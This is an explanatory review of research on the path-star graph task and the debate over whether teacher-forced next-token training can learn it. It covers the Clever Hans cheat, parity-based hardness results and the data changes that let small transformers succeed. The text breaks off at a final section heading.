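# Can Language Models Learn the Path-Star Task? Responses to "The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction"

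## What is the path-star task, and what did Bachmann and Nagarajan claim?

The path-star task is a small path-finding problem used to study what language models can learn from standard training. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan introduced it in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). A person can solve an instance in a few seconds with a pencil, but the models they trained on it did no better than guessing. They blamed the training method rather than the architecture. Almost every large language model is first trained with that method, so the paper drew a series of replies, several of which got models to learn the task. The paper made more than one claim, and whether those replies refute it depends on which claim is being tested.

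### Next-token prediction and teacher-forcing

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in this task, numbers) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The phrase "next-token prediction" covers two uses of this ability, and Bachmann and Nagarajan begin by pulling them apart. When the model generates text, it produces one token, adds it to its input and repeats, so every prediction builds on its own earlier output. During training it works through a known correct answer instead, and it predicts each token of that answer while receiving the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have produced itself. This is teacher-forcing. For a prompt p and an answer r₁, …, rₙ, training minimises

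−Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | p, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the answer tokens only.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks, teacher-forcing never produces an accurate next-token predictor. This differs from a familiar criticism of next-token prediction, which is that errors compound during generation. If a model gets each token right with probability 1 − ε, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability of about (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. That criticism assumes that training produced an accurate predictor, one with a small ε.

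### The task and the cheat

A path-star graph has D arms that extend from a single start node. Each arm has M nodes, counting the start node. The arms don't branch, and they meet only at the start node. The model receives a list of all the edges in random order (an edge-wise shuffle), followed by the start node and a target node at the end of one arm. It must write out that arm from start to target.

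Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small instance with D = 3 and M = 4. The start is 4, the target is 7, and the edges, in one shuffled order, are:

5 10 | 8 2 | 4 9 | 2 7 | 1 3 | 10 6 | 4 5 | 9 1 | 4 8

Within each edge, the node nearer the start comes first. The correct answer is 4 8 2 7. The other two arms are 4 5 10 6 and 4 9 1 3.

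The first node after the start is the only position in the answer that requires a choice. Node 4 leads to 8, 5 and 9. A model that picks one of these at random and then follows the arm will be right one time in three. In general, the chance level for the task is 1/D.

The easy solution is to work backward from the far end of the arm, node 7. Node 7 is the second member of only one edge, "2 7", so 2 comes before it. Node 2 is the second member of "8 2", so 8 comes before that, and "4 8" completes the arm. Reversing this trace gives the answer without any search. The task is difficult because the model has to write 8 before 2, so it must do the backward lookups internally before it produces the first node.

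Teacher-forcing lets the model skip most of this work. When the model predicts the node after 8, its input already contains the correct 8, so it can find the edge that begins with 8, "8 2", and copy the 2. It can get from 2 to 7 the same way, without using the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

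Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the Clever Hans cheat from the shortcuts that machine-learning researchers usually worry about. Those shortcuts link the question to the answer through an accidental pattern, and they fail when the test data change. The Clever Hans cheat instead links one part of the answer to the next. It works on every example, so even unlimited training data would not prevent a model from learning it.

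### Why the first node should be hard to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat leads to the failure in two steps. Early in training, the model learns the edge-copying rule, which is simple enough for an induction head, a common transformer circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what followed it. The loss on the later nodes drops to almost nothing, so those nodes stop contributing to learning. The remaining loss is on the first node, which the rule cannot predict because three edges begin with 4. To predict it, the model must chain M − 2 lookups, and its only remaining feedback is whether the end result was correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this first node the "indecipherable token".

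The lost supervision would have been useful. In the example, the first backward lookup gives 2 and the next gives 8, so a model that still had to work out 2 from the prompt alone would get feedback on the intermediate step.

Proposition 3 of the paper gives a lower bound on learning time. Suppose that a learner builds its algorithm by choosing each of l sequential steps from a set C of candidate subroutines, so there are |C|^l possible algorithms. Suppose also that getting any single step wrong changes the supervised tokens completely. Then learning from those tokens alone takes time of order |C|^l at least, because a nearly correct algorithm scores no better than a completely wrong one. For example, the learner's first step from 7 might wrongly take the node that opens the next edge in the list, which is 1. A correct second lookup then leads from 1 to 9. The loss shows that 9 should have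 been 8, but not which of the two steps was wrong. With ten candidate subroutines, there are a thousand possible algorithms for an arm of M = 5 nodes and 10¹⁸ for an arm of M = 20.

The proposition depends on assumptions listed in the paper's Remark 1. It may not hold if pretraining has already taught the model path-finding with the steps spelled out, or if the arm is very short, since a single lookup suffices at M = 3. It may also not hold if the model favours algorithms that repeat one subroutine, because the model then has only |C| options to try. This last exception is awkward because the backward trace repeats a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede in their limitations appendix that it could make the path-star task tractable, but reply that one could construct similar tasks whose steps differ from one another.

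Remark 1 also allows for memorisation. A graph with |E| edges has |E|! possible edge orders, and a model that had seen them all could store the first node's position in the list for each order. With D = 2 and M = 5 there are 8 edges and 40,320 orders, well below the 200,000 training examples in the experiments. Memorisation was therefore possible for the smallest graph, but the models did not learn to do it. With D = 5 there are 20 edges and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many for the training set to cover.

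None of this formally proves that a network trained by gradient descent must fail, as the paper acknowledges in its limitations appendix. For support, it cites *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022), which showed that, for a broad family of functions, there is an exponential gap between learning with intermediate supervision and learning without it. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) later gave a more direct result, showing that once a model has perfected the cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning the full parity function. That function computes whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and it is notoriously hard to learn with gradient-based training.

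### Three claims

The paper's case contains three claims of very different standing:

- (a) Ordinary next-token training fails on the path-star task.
- (b) It fails because the Clever Hans cheat absorbs the supervision that the model needs to learn the first node.
- (c) Similar failures should affect richer tasks that require planning ahead, such as writing stories.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested (a) thoroughly within a narrow setting, tested (b) with several interventions, and for the most part conjectured (c).

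### The evidence that ordinary training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer that starts from random weights. GPT-2 large is a 36-layer transformer pretrained on text. Mamba is a recurrent architecture, also trained from scratch and included to check that the problem was not limited to transformers. Each training set held 200,000 graphs of one fixed shape, with node labels from a pool of 100 values. The test graphs had the same shape and came from the same distribution, so only the labels and the order of the edges were new. They trained the models to perfect accuracy on the training data where they could, and ran the models that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs in case they generalised late.

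The table gives the percentage of test graphs for which each model wrote the whole arm correctly, in the order GPT-Mini / GPT-2 large / Mamba. The last two columns are for the interventions described below.

| Graph | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed answer | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2, M = 5 | 50 | 49.8 / 48.9 / 48.5 | 99.7 / 99.9 / 98.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 0 |
| D = 2, M = 20 | 50 | 49.1 / 49.2 / 48.7 | 99.8 / 99.9 / 96.2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
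| D = 5, M = 5 | 20 | 19.1 / 19.4 / 20.2 | 100 / 99.6 / 99.1 | 0 / 99.0 / 0 |
| D = 10, M = 5 | 10 | 8.1 / 10.3 / 9.3 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 99.5 | 0 / 97.8 / 0 |
| D = 20, M = 5 | 5 | 0 / 3.5 / 0 | 0 / 99.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Up to D = 10, models trained the ordinary way score almost exactly at chance. The D = 20 results are harder to interpret because the models struggled to fit even the training data. The two smaller models also scored zero on reversed answers, so their zeros under ordinary training are little evidence about teacher-forcing.

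The model fails at the first node of the arm, not through small mistakes that accumulate along it. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied GPT-Mini with the correct first node, it completed the rest almost perfectly, even on arms of 40 nodes.

Other groups have found the same thing. Frydenlund trained smaller transformers on two million graphs, with a fresh shuffle at every epoch, and none learned the task in its original form in eleven runs at each of D = 2, 3, 4 and 5. Hu and colleagues got at most 1/D accuracy from a standard transformer on three graph shapes. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token model with D = 5 fits its training data but scores at chance on test data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) also reproduces the failure, but it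 is a less independent check because Nagarajan is a co-author. Together, these results make (a) very well supported for the original setting.

The result is also narrow. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models such as Llama 2 or Mistral, and they did not vary the arm length within a training set. In an online FAQ, Nagarajan adds that the result concerns what happens when someone tries to teach a model a missing skill by next-token training on demonstrations, not whether today's chatbots can solve the puzzle.

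### The evidence that the cheat is to blame

To test whether the models had learned the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a randomly chosen first node on them and let them continue. In the running example, the model might be given "4 5" although the target is 7. A model using the cheat will then write 10 and 6, and end up at the wrong leaf. For D up to 10, all three models followed the forced arm on at least 95.9% of test graphs, and usually on more than 99%.

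This shows that the model used the cheat, but not that the cheat did any harm, because a model that had solved the task properly might use the same rule for the later nodes. If the cheat did do harm, it may have interfered directly, by changing the network so that it could no longer learn a first node that is easy to learn on its own. Or the first node may be hard to learn on its own, and the cheat only removed helpful supervision from the later nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan therefore trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, which leaves no later nodes to cheat on. It scored 50.2% with D = 2, 18.9% with D = 5 and 10.4% with D = 10 (all at M = 5), which is again chance. That favours lost supervision over direct interference. Frydenlund got the same result with smaller models and reports that one of the paper's authors confirmed in correspondence that this was the intended reading.

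Teacherless training tries to restore the lost supervision, which should help if that loss is the problem. It still trains the model to predict the correct answer, but replaces the revealed answer tokens in the input with identical dummy tokens. In the example, the model must now produce 4 8 2 7 from the prompt alone. It cannot look up what follows 8, because it is no longer given 8 as part of the answer. The easiest unknown node to find is now 2, one lookup back from the target, and once the model can find 2, it can use that to find 8.

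GPT-2 large learned four of the six graph shapes this way, the three in the table and one with D = 2 and M = 10, on which it reached 98.8% accuracy. With D = 5, accuracy rose on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as expected if the model traces the path backward. These successes are the best evidence for (b), since the same network on the same kind of graphs went from chance to near-perfect accuracy once the cheat was unavailable. But removing the cheat does not guarantee that the first node becomes learnable. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph and Mamba learned none, which makes five successes in eighteen attempts. In most of the failures, the model could not even fit its training data.

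Reversing the answer worked much better. If the model writes 7 2 8 4, it can find each node with a single lookup from the one before, and accuracy rises above 96% for every model up to D = 10. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that gradient descent can learn the right-to-left solution and that the indecipherable first node was the obstacle. The first conclusion seems too strong. A model that writes the arm in reverse does one lookup per token, and each intermediate result is in its input. In the original task, the model has to work out the entire chain before any of it appears in the input. The reversal result shows that the models can learn the individual step, but not how hard it is for them to learn to compose the steps.

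### From path-star to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan extend their claim to richer tasks mainly by analogy. They imagine training a model on novels in which a conflict comes first, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The novelist had to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. They suggest that a teacher-forced model would learn to fit the resolution from the pages already in its input, and so would not use it to learn how the earlier parts were planned. They expect such a model to generate arbitrary conflicts and patch them up afterwards. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that a test would not be straightforward. In their limitations appendix, they say that they have not characterised the range of affected problems and that it is unclear whether the failure carries over to everyday text generation.

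The paper's only experiment beyond path-finding is three-digit addition. GPT-Mini learned it from fewer samples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and from fewer still when the digits of the sum were reversed. This gap in sample efficiency is far less severe than a collapse to chance, and Bachmann and Nagarajan could not identify what the cheat would be in addition.

Nagarajan's later work keeps to this milder version. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained models on abstract tasks that reward new and varied output, such as naming two "sibling" nodes and then their common parent in a graph the model must infer from its training examples. Models trained on next-token prediction did worse than those trained with multi-token methods and copied more from the training set, but they did learn something. The paper describes this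 as data-inefficiency, in contrast to the breakdown on path-star. In the *FAQ*, Nagarajan grants that the striking failure needs arms that never branch, whereas language branches constantly. The *FAQ* reduces (c) to a suspicion that even a model that recovers from such cheats may have wasted data and compute on learning them.

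## What makes the first node so hard to learn?

The Clever Hans cheat leaves a model with one useful piece of feedback per example, namely whether it got the first node right. This alone doesn't explain the failure, because the prompt contains the whole graph and the target, and in the running example two backward lookups lead from 7 to 8. Something must make even this short procedure hard to learn from its end result. In 2024, Frydenlund looked for the cause by simplifying the task piece by piece until models could learn it.

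### Simplifying the task

Frydenlund worked mostly with small decoder-only models, which are transformers like GPT where each position can use only earlier positions. The models had six layers, half as many as GPT-Mini, and every arm had M = 5 nodes. In early runs on modified versions of the task, models seemed to succeed or fail at random, so Frydenlund repeated each setting with 11 random seeds. A trial counted as a success if the model wrote at least 95% of the arms correctly.

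The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model learned the task. Where this is zero, the models still guess right one time in D. The text below explains the changes in the third column.

| Model | Shuffle | Change | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only | Edge-wise | None (original task) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-only | Edge-wise | Reversed answer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
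| Decoder-only | Edge-wise | First node only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-only | Arm-wise | None | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Decoder-only | Arm-wise | Query first | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Decoder-only | Edge-wise | Query first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoder-only | Edge-wise | Query first, structured samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Edge-wise | Structured samples | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder-only | Edge-wise | Structured samples | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
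| Encoder-only, larger | Edge-wise | Structured samples | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The first two rows reproduce the original failure and the success with reversed answers. The third row is the first-node-only test, which failed here as it had for GPT-2 large.

Frydenlund's reading of that third result changed. An earlier workshop version, *On the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), presented it as evidence against the Clever Hans explanation and called the cheat a red herring. After corresponding with one of the original authors, Frydenlund described their claim as being about a hypothetical moment early in training, when the model still has the whole arm as supervision and could use it to learn the first node. The cheat then absorbs that supervision and also blocks other ways of recovering it.

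The clarified claim still rests on the assumption that the first node is very hard to learn without the rest of the arm. The experiment confirms this assumption but does not show why it is true.

### The order of the prompt

One suspect is the shuffle. An edge-wise shuffle scatters each arm across the prompt, and the model has to put it back together. Frydenlund therefore tried an arm-wise shuffle, which changes the order of the arms but keeps the edges of each arm together and in sequence. The running example might then read:

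4 5 | 5 10 | 10 6 | 4 8 | 8 2 | 2 7 | 4 9 | 9 1 | 1 3

With this change, all 11 trials succeeded at D = 2, but only one succeeded at D = 4 and one at D = 5. The remaining trouble came from the position of the query, the part of the prompt that names the start and the target. The query originally followed the graph, and because a decoder-only model can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, it had to process every edge without information about the target. When Frydenlund moved the query to the front, every trial succeeded at every D. When the edges were again shuffled individually, every trial failed even with the query in front.

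The edge-wise shuffle is therefore a large part of the difficulty. But the arm-wise version allows a shortcut. All arms have the same length, so the edge containing the first node always sits M − 2 edges before the edge that ends in the target. In the list above, "4 8" comes two edges before "2 7", so a model can find 7, jump back a fixed distance and read off 8 without tracing the arm. Success on the arm-wise version shows that models can learn the task when they don't need the chain of lookups, but it doesn't explain why they can't learn the chain.

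### Overfitting

In the failed trials, the loss usually kept falling on the training graphs while it rose on new ones, because the models were learning rules that fit only the training graphs. Lower learning rates, larger batches and stronger regularisation did not help.

Frydenlund traces the overfitting to the number of possible examples. If |V| is the number of available labels, that number is

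Z = |V|! / (|V| − D(M − 1) − 1)! × D.

The fraction counts the ways to place labels on the graph's D(M − 1) + 1 nodes, and the factor D counts the possible targets. For D = 2 and M = 5, the graph has nine nodes. With the 100 labels of the original experiments, Z is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, so Frydenlund's two million training examples cover roughly one possibility in 700 billion. With only nine labels, Z would be 725,760.

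In such a sparse sample, the same graph practically never appears with two different targets, so the model can fit an example with a rule that has nothing to do with paths. For example, if only one training graph contains both 3 and 10 and has 7 as its target, the rule "if 3 and 10 are present and the target is 7, answer 8" gets that example right but is useless on any other graph.

To block such rules, Frydenlund added "structured samples" to each training batch. Each one repeats a graph from the batch with a different target. Alongside the running example with target 7, the batch might include the same nine edges with target 6, for which the answer is 4 5 10 6. The two prompts differ only in their target, so a rule that ignores the target can't fit both.

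For the small decoder-only models with an edge-wise shuffle, one structured sample per graph prevented overfitting in every trial at D = 3, 4 and 5, but none of those trials learned the task within the 100 epochs allowed. With two structured samples per graph, or with a larger model, every trial at D = 3 overfitted again. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later addressed overfitting more directly by generating new examples throughout training and using only as many labels as the graph has nodes. Overfitting had made the original experiments harder than necessary, but decoder-only models still failed without it, even on graphs of nine nodes.

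### Models that read the prompt in both directions

Structured samples helped other architectures more. An encoder-decoder model reads the prompt with an encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, and then writes the answer from left to right with a decoder. With the edge-wise shuffle and no structured samples, it failed in every trial, so reading the prompt in one direction can't be the only obstacle. With one structured sample per graph, it succeeded in one of 11 trials at D = 2 and three at D = 3. With two per graph, it succeeded in five of 11 at D = 3. It never succeeded at D = 4 or 5 at this size.

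In these few successful trials, the model learned the first node with ordinary teacher-forcing, even though the cheat was available throughout. Losing the supervision from the rest of the arm therefore makes the first node hard to learn, but not impossible. The model did have some extra help, since structured samples hint that the target matters.

The encoder-only model did much better. It places the prompt and the answer slots in a single network where every position can attend to every other. During training, it learns to fill in randomly hidden nodes of the answer. The small version learned the task reliably only at D = 2. A larger version, trained with structured samples, succeeded in 91% to 100% of trials at every D. Without structured samples, its success rate fell from 100% at D = 2 to 18% at D = 5, so overfitting was an obstacle for this model.

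The encoder-only model's results don't isolate the effect of its architecture, because random hiding often removes the node that the cheat needs. But the training method can't be the whole explanation. Frydenlund gave the same training to a model with separate networks for the prompt and the answer. With one structured sample, it succeeded in 64% of trials at D = 2, 9% at D = 3 and none beyond that, and a larger version never succeeded. Making the decoder-only model larger did not help either. Frydenlund suggests that the encoder-only model may first write the target into the last answer slot and then use it to read the graph, which separate networks would prevent, but no experiment tested this.

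### Can a decoder-only model represent the solution?

The decoder-only model fails even though some setting of its weights would solve the task. Frydenlund showed this with programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to computations a transformer can perform. If a RASP program solves a task, at least one transformer can solve it too.

For models that read in both directions, the simplest programs move along the arms one edge at a time, so the number of layers they need grows in proportion to the arm length M. A faster program joins neighbouring edges into stretches of two, then joins those into stretches of four, and so on. For an arm of 20 nodes, this takes about five rounds rather than 18 steps.

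The program for decoder-only models is more awkward because information can only flow toward later positions. It needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. In the shuffled prompt of the running example, the edges of the arm 4 9 1 3 appear in the order "4 9", "1 3", "9 1". The program starts at "4 9" and records 9 as the arm's first node. The arm's next edge, "9 1", comes later in the prompt, so the program carries the 9 forward to it. The last edge, "1 3", came earlier, so the program retrieves the 3 from it while at "9 1". With the first node and the end of the arm now in one place, it can check whether 3 is the target. The program also requires the query to come first in the prompt.

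The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't quite cover the networks in the experiments, because the decoder-only program uses several attention operations for each step along the arm and, as written, may need more than their six layers. The proof still offers a plausible reason for the gap between architectures. A decoder-only model has to learn two routing rules and when to apply each, while a model that reads in both directions can use one rule everywhere.

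### The link to parity

Hu and colleagues used learning theory to prove that once a model has perfected the cheat, the first node is at least as hard to learn as parity (whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones).

The proof turns a string of bits into a path-star graph with two arms. Take the string 1 0 1. Label nine nodes from −4 to 4, make 0 the start, and connect it to 1 and −1. Each bit then controls one further step outward. If the bit is 0, each arm continues to a node with the same sign. If the bit is 1, the arms swap signs. For 1 0 1 this gives the arms

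0, 1, −2, −3, 4 and 0, −1, 2, 3, −4.

Now let the target be 4. An arm that ends at 4 started at 1 if the signs swapped an even number of times, and at −1 if they swapped an odd number. Here the first node is 1, and the string has an even number of ones. Any method that always finds the first node can therefore compute the parity of M − 2 bits.

Parity is hard for gradient-based training because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A rule that uses every bit but one is right on exactly half of all strings, the same as guessing. Researchers conjecture that the number of examples and computations needed to learn parity grows exponentially with the length of the string. Bachmann and Nagarajan conceded an exception for models that favour repeating one subroutine, but a program can compute parity by repeating one step, flipping its running answer whenever the next bit is 1, and gradient-based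 training still struggles with it.

The parity theorem gives a good reason to expect trouble as arms grow, but it doesn't explain why models fail on a graph of nine nodes. At M = 20 it corresponds to 18 bits and 262,144 possible strings. At M = 5, where Frydenlund's models failed, it corresponds to three bits and eight strings, which a model could memorise. The experiments also use random labels in a random order, and the theorem doesn't measure how much difficulty these add.

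### Storing the graph in the weights

The difficulty also depends on whether the graph is in the prompt or in the model's weights. In the original task, every prompt contains a new graph with newly drawn labels. Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead fixed a single, very large path-star graph and had the model memorise it. In some training examples, the model had to predict a neighbour of a given node, and together these examples covered every edge in both directions. In others, which covered 75% of the arms, it was given the last node of an arm and had to produce the whole arm from the start. It was tested on the remaining arms, whose edges it had seen only individually.

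The graphs had 5,000 arms of 5 nodes, or 10,000 arms of 6 or 10 nodes. On graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes, ordinary next-token training reached accuracies as high as 100% on the unseen arms. A random guess among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. A transformer with the same number of layers did no better than chance when it had to read a graph with D = 2 and M = 5 from the prompt.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues then trained the model to produce only the first node of each arm, with no feedback on the later nodes. Accuracy on unseen arms again reached as much as 100%, for both a transformer and Mamba. The same kind of training had failed in Frydenlund's third row. If feedback on the later nodes were teaching models to trace the path, one would expect the models that wrote whole arms to learn the nodes in order from the target backward, but they did not.

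They propose an explanation based on the embeddings, the vectors with which a network represents each label. As the model memorised the edges, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm became similar, although the two nodes never appeared together as an edge. The model can then find the first node by picking the neighbour of the start whose vector best matches the target's, instead of following a chain of lookups. When they froze the embeddings to prevent this arrangement, the model failed to learn the task even after 50,000 epochs. It is still not known why training deep networks produces this arrangement.

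The original task cannot be solved this way, because labels 7 and 8 may share an arm in one prompt and sit on different arms in the next, so no fixed vector can record which labels belong together. The result therefore does not contradict the original failure, but it does show that next-token training can teach a model to choose a first node several steps ahead, without help from the later nodes, when the model can store the right relationships in its weights.

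### Is the task hard because it is sensitive?

Frydenlund's 2024 study conjectures that the task is hard to learn because it is sensitive, meaning that a small change in the input can greatly change the output. In the running example, replacing the target 7 with 6 changes one token of the prompt but every node of the answer after the start. Earlier research had found that transformers have trouble learning sensitive functions. Parity is the extreme case because flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the theorem of Hu and colleagues fits the conjecture well. However, Frydenlund could not find a satisfactory formal definition of sensitivity for the path-star task, which makes the conjecture difficult to test.

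The first attempt used the larger encoder-only model. When some nodes of the answer are visible during training, the model can rely on them as well as on the target, which should make the first node less sensitive to any one token. Hiding the whole answer should then make learning much harder. It made no difference at D = 2, 3 or 4, but at D = 5 the success rate fell from 100% to 64%. Frydenlund suspects longer arms would widen the gap, but did not test them.

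The second attempt, in the 2025 paper, used decoder-only models and changed the query. During training, Frydenlund replaced the target with several nodes drawn at random from the correct arm, so that the answer no longer depended on a single token. Models began to learn the task on small graphs, as the conjecture predicts. Frydenlund then ran a control with only one randomly drawn node in the query, which made the answer depend on a single token again. This version should have failed if sensitivity were the obstacle, but it worked better than the version with several nodes.

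Frydenlund concludes that the conjecture has little empirical support and credits both successes to subtask decomposition, in which easier examples teach the model shorter pieces of the backward trace. In the limitations section of the 2025 paper, however, Frydenlund still counts the conjecture as a possible explanation, because the additional nodes may have introduced noise that hid a real benefit from lower sensitivity.

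## Can an ordinary next-token model learn the task if its training data changes?

In the 2025 paper, Frydenlund found that several small but quite different changes to the training data let decoder-only models learn the path-star task on small graphs by ordinary next-token training. Some of these changes leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available, so removing it isn't necessary for a model to learn the first node.

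### A cleaner baseline

Frydenlund started from the setup that prevents overfitting, with 100 million fresh graphs and only as many labels as nodes. The query came before the graph. The models had eight layers, enough to follow an arm of five or seven nodes one edge at a time. Frydenlund ran each setting with five random seeds and kept the 95% threshold for success.

With no further changes, all 40 trials failed, across D = 2 to 5 and M = 5 and 7. In 39 of them, the model learned the cheat perfectly but chose the first node with only chance accuracy. In the remaining trial, it did not learn the cheat either.

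Changing the order of the edges helped. Frydenlund kept the edges of each arm in sequence but interleaved the arms, so that the running example might read:

4 9 | 4 5 | 9 1 | 4 8 | 5 10 | 8 2 | 1 3 | 10 6 | 2 7

In this order, each edge comes after the one that leads to it, so a decoder-only model can carry the first node forward along the arm with a single rule. The model can't jump back a fixed distance from the target, as it can with the arm-wise shuffle. At M = 5, every trial succeeded for D = 2, 3 and 4, and three of five succeeded for D = 5. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from reading scattered edges in one direction. The other changes Frydenlund tested keep the harder edge-wise shuffle.

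### Supervision adulteration

Frydenlund calls the underlying problem supervision adulteration, in which extra information in the training examples spoils the signal they were supposed to give. Supervision here includes both the labels the model must predict and everything the designer puts in its input. In the path-star task, the labels could have taught path-finding, but the edge list and the revealed nodes together turn predicting them into a copying exercise.

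So far this is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of lost supervision, but Frydenlund disagrees with them about what the model needs in order to recover. Their teacherless training removes the cheat. Frydenlund argues that the model needs subtask decomposition, meaning a training signal for shorter pieces of the backward trace, and that the cheat can stay if the signal comes from another source.

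The simplest way to provide that signal is the change that Frydenlund ran as a control for the sensitivity conjecture, which draws the target at random from the correct arm and leaves the answer unchanged. For the arm 4 8 2 7, this gives three possible queries:

- If the target is 8, the model can copy the first node from the query.
- If the target is 2, the model must find the edge "8 2" and take the 8, which is one lookup.
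- If the target is 7, as in the original task, the model must find "2 7" and then "8 2", which is two lookups.

Each query needs one more lookup than the previous query. A model that can already get from 2 to 8 only has to learn the step from 7 to 2, whereas in the original task it has to learn the whole chain before its accuracy improves at all. This change doesn't block the cheat, since the model is still given the correct 8 when it predicts 2. At test time, the target is always the end of the arm.

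With this change, 16 of 20 trials succeeded at M = 5. Frydenlund then repeated the experiment under the original conditions, with a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the query after the graph, and only three of 20 trials succeeded. This may explain why the same change did not work for Hu and colleagues. Under those conditions, a researcher who ran only one or two seeds would probably see only failures.

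### Other ways to supply shorter pieces

Frydenlund also hid some of the revealed answer nodes or replaced them with random ones. If the model has to write 2 while the 8 before it is hidden, it can't look up the edge that leaves 8, so it has to work back from 7. This resembles teacherless training but hides only part of the answer, using noise techniques common in ordinary language-model training.

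Another change was to train mostly on trees and test on path-star graphs. Suppose node 8 in the example also led to a dead end, node 11. The model would then have to write the dead end first and the branch with the target last, giving 4 8 11 2 7. After 8, the copying rule no longer determines what comes next, because both "8 11" and "8 2" begin with 8. The model has to work out which branch contains 7, a smaller path-star problem inside the larger one. These graphs, which Frydenlund calls split trees, made up 90% of the training examples, and ordinary path-star graphs made up the rest.

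A simpler change was to train the model on arms of mixed lengths, from two nodes up to M. When the number of arms varied instead and their length stayed fixed at M = 5, no trial succeeded. That fits Frydenlund's explanation, because a graph with fewer arms still needs the same number of lookups.

Finally, Frydenlund added a second loss that makes the model rank future nodes. At the start node 4, the model must score 8 above 2, 2 above 7, and all three above every node on the other arms. Frydenlund acknowledges that because this changes the objective, its success doesn't show whether next-token prediction alone is enough.

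The table gives the percentage of successful trials for D = 2 / 3 / 4 / 5, in that order. A dash marks a setting with no reported result. For mixed lengths, M is the length of the longest arm, and the test graphs mixed arm lengths in the same way.

| Change | M = 5 | M = 7 | M = 9 | M = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | – | – |
| Arms interleaved in order | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 100 / 60 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / – / – | 0 / 0 / – / – |
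| Random target on the arm | 100 / 100 / 80 / 40 | 100 / 80 / 20 / 40 | – | – |
| Answer nodes hidden or replaced | 80 / 80 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 80 / – / – | 20 / 0 / – / – |
| Split trees | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 / 20 / 60 | 80 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 for every D tested |
| Mixed arm lengths | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 0 / – / – / – |
| Ranking future nodes | 100 / 100 / 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 / 80 / 60 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 60 | 100 / 100 / 60 / 0 |

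Every change helps at M = 5 but eventually stops working as the graphs grow. Ranking future nodes scales best, but at M = 15 it succeeded in only three of five trials with D = 2 and in none with D = 3. Some settings with no successful trials still showed progress. At M = 12 and D = 5, for example, all five ranking trials had risen well above chance when training stopped. Frydenlund does not know why the methods fail to scale.

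Frydenlund's conclusion that subtask decomposition is necessary for learning the task seems too strong, because the interleaved order succeeded without any easier examples, with every arm the same length and the target always at the end. Decomposition is also not always sufficient. Trees that could split into up to four branches also created smaller subproblems, but training on them reached the 95% mark reliably only on the smallest graph. A safer conclusion is that shorter pieces of the trace make the edge-wise task learnable on small graphs, and that the cheat does not have to be removed first.

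### Finding the end of a known arm

If choosing among the arms were the hard part, a model should do well once the choice has been made. Frydenlund tested this with scratchpads, notes that a model writes before its answer. The notes had to list the first and last node of every arm. In the running example, they would read 5 6, 8 7, 9 3 when sorted by first node. Once the model has written 5, it only has to follow that arm to its end at 6.

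Frydenlund tested four versions, which differed in the order within each pair and in which node determined the sorting. Across D = 2 to 5 at M = 5, the models learned the task in only four of 80 trials, all at D = 2. In the failed trials, the models could usually list and sort the nodes on one side of the pairs, but they guessed how to match them to the nodes on the other side. When given the correct pairs, the models wrote the correct arm every time.

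With another scratchpad, the models had to list the nodes of the correct arm, in any order. Listing them backward from the target would have made the task trivial, but the models did not learn this order by themselves. They still learned the task in every trial at M = 5. At M = 9, they succeeded only with two or three arms.

From these results, Frydenlund argues that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm from its scattered edges, not in planning. The models failed even when they had nothing to choose, which is good evidence that reconstruction is difficult. Whether this rules out planning depends on how planning is defined. Bachmann and Nagarajan call path-star a planning task because the model must work out later nodes before it writes an earlier one, and they also trace the failure to the chain of lookups this requires.

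### Is the original claim "unfounded"?

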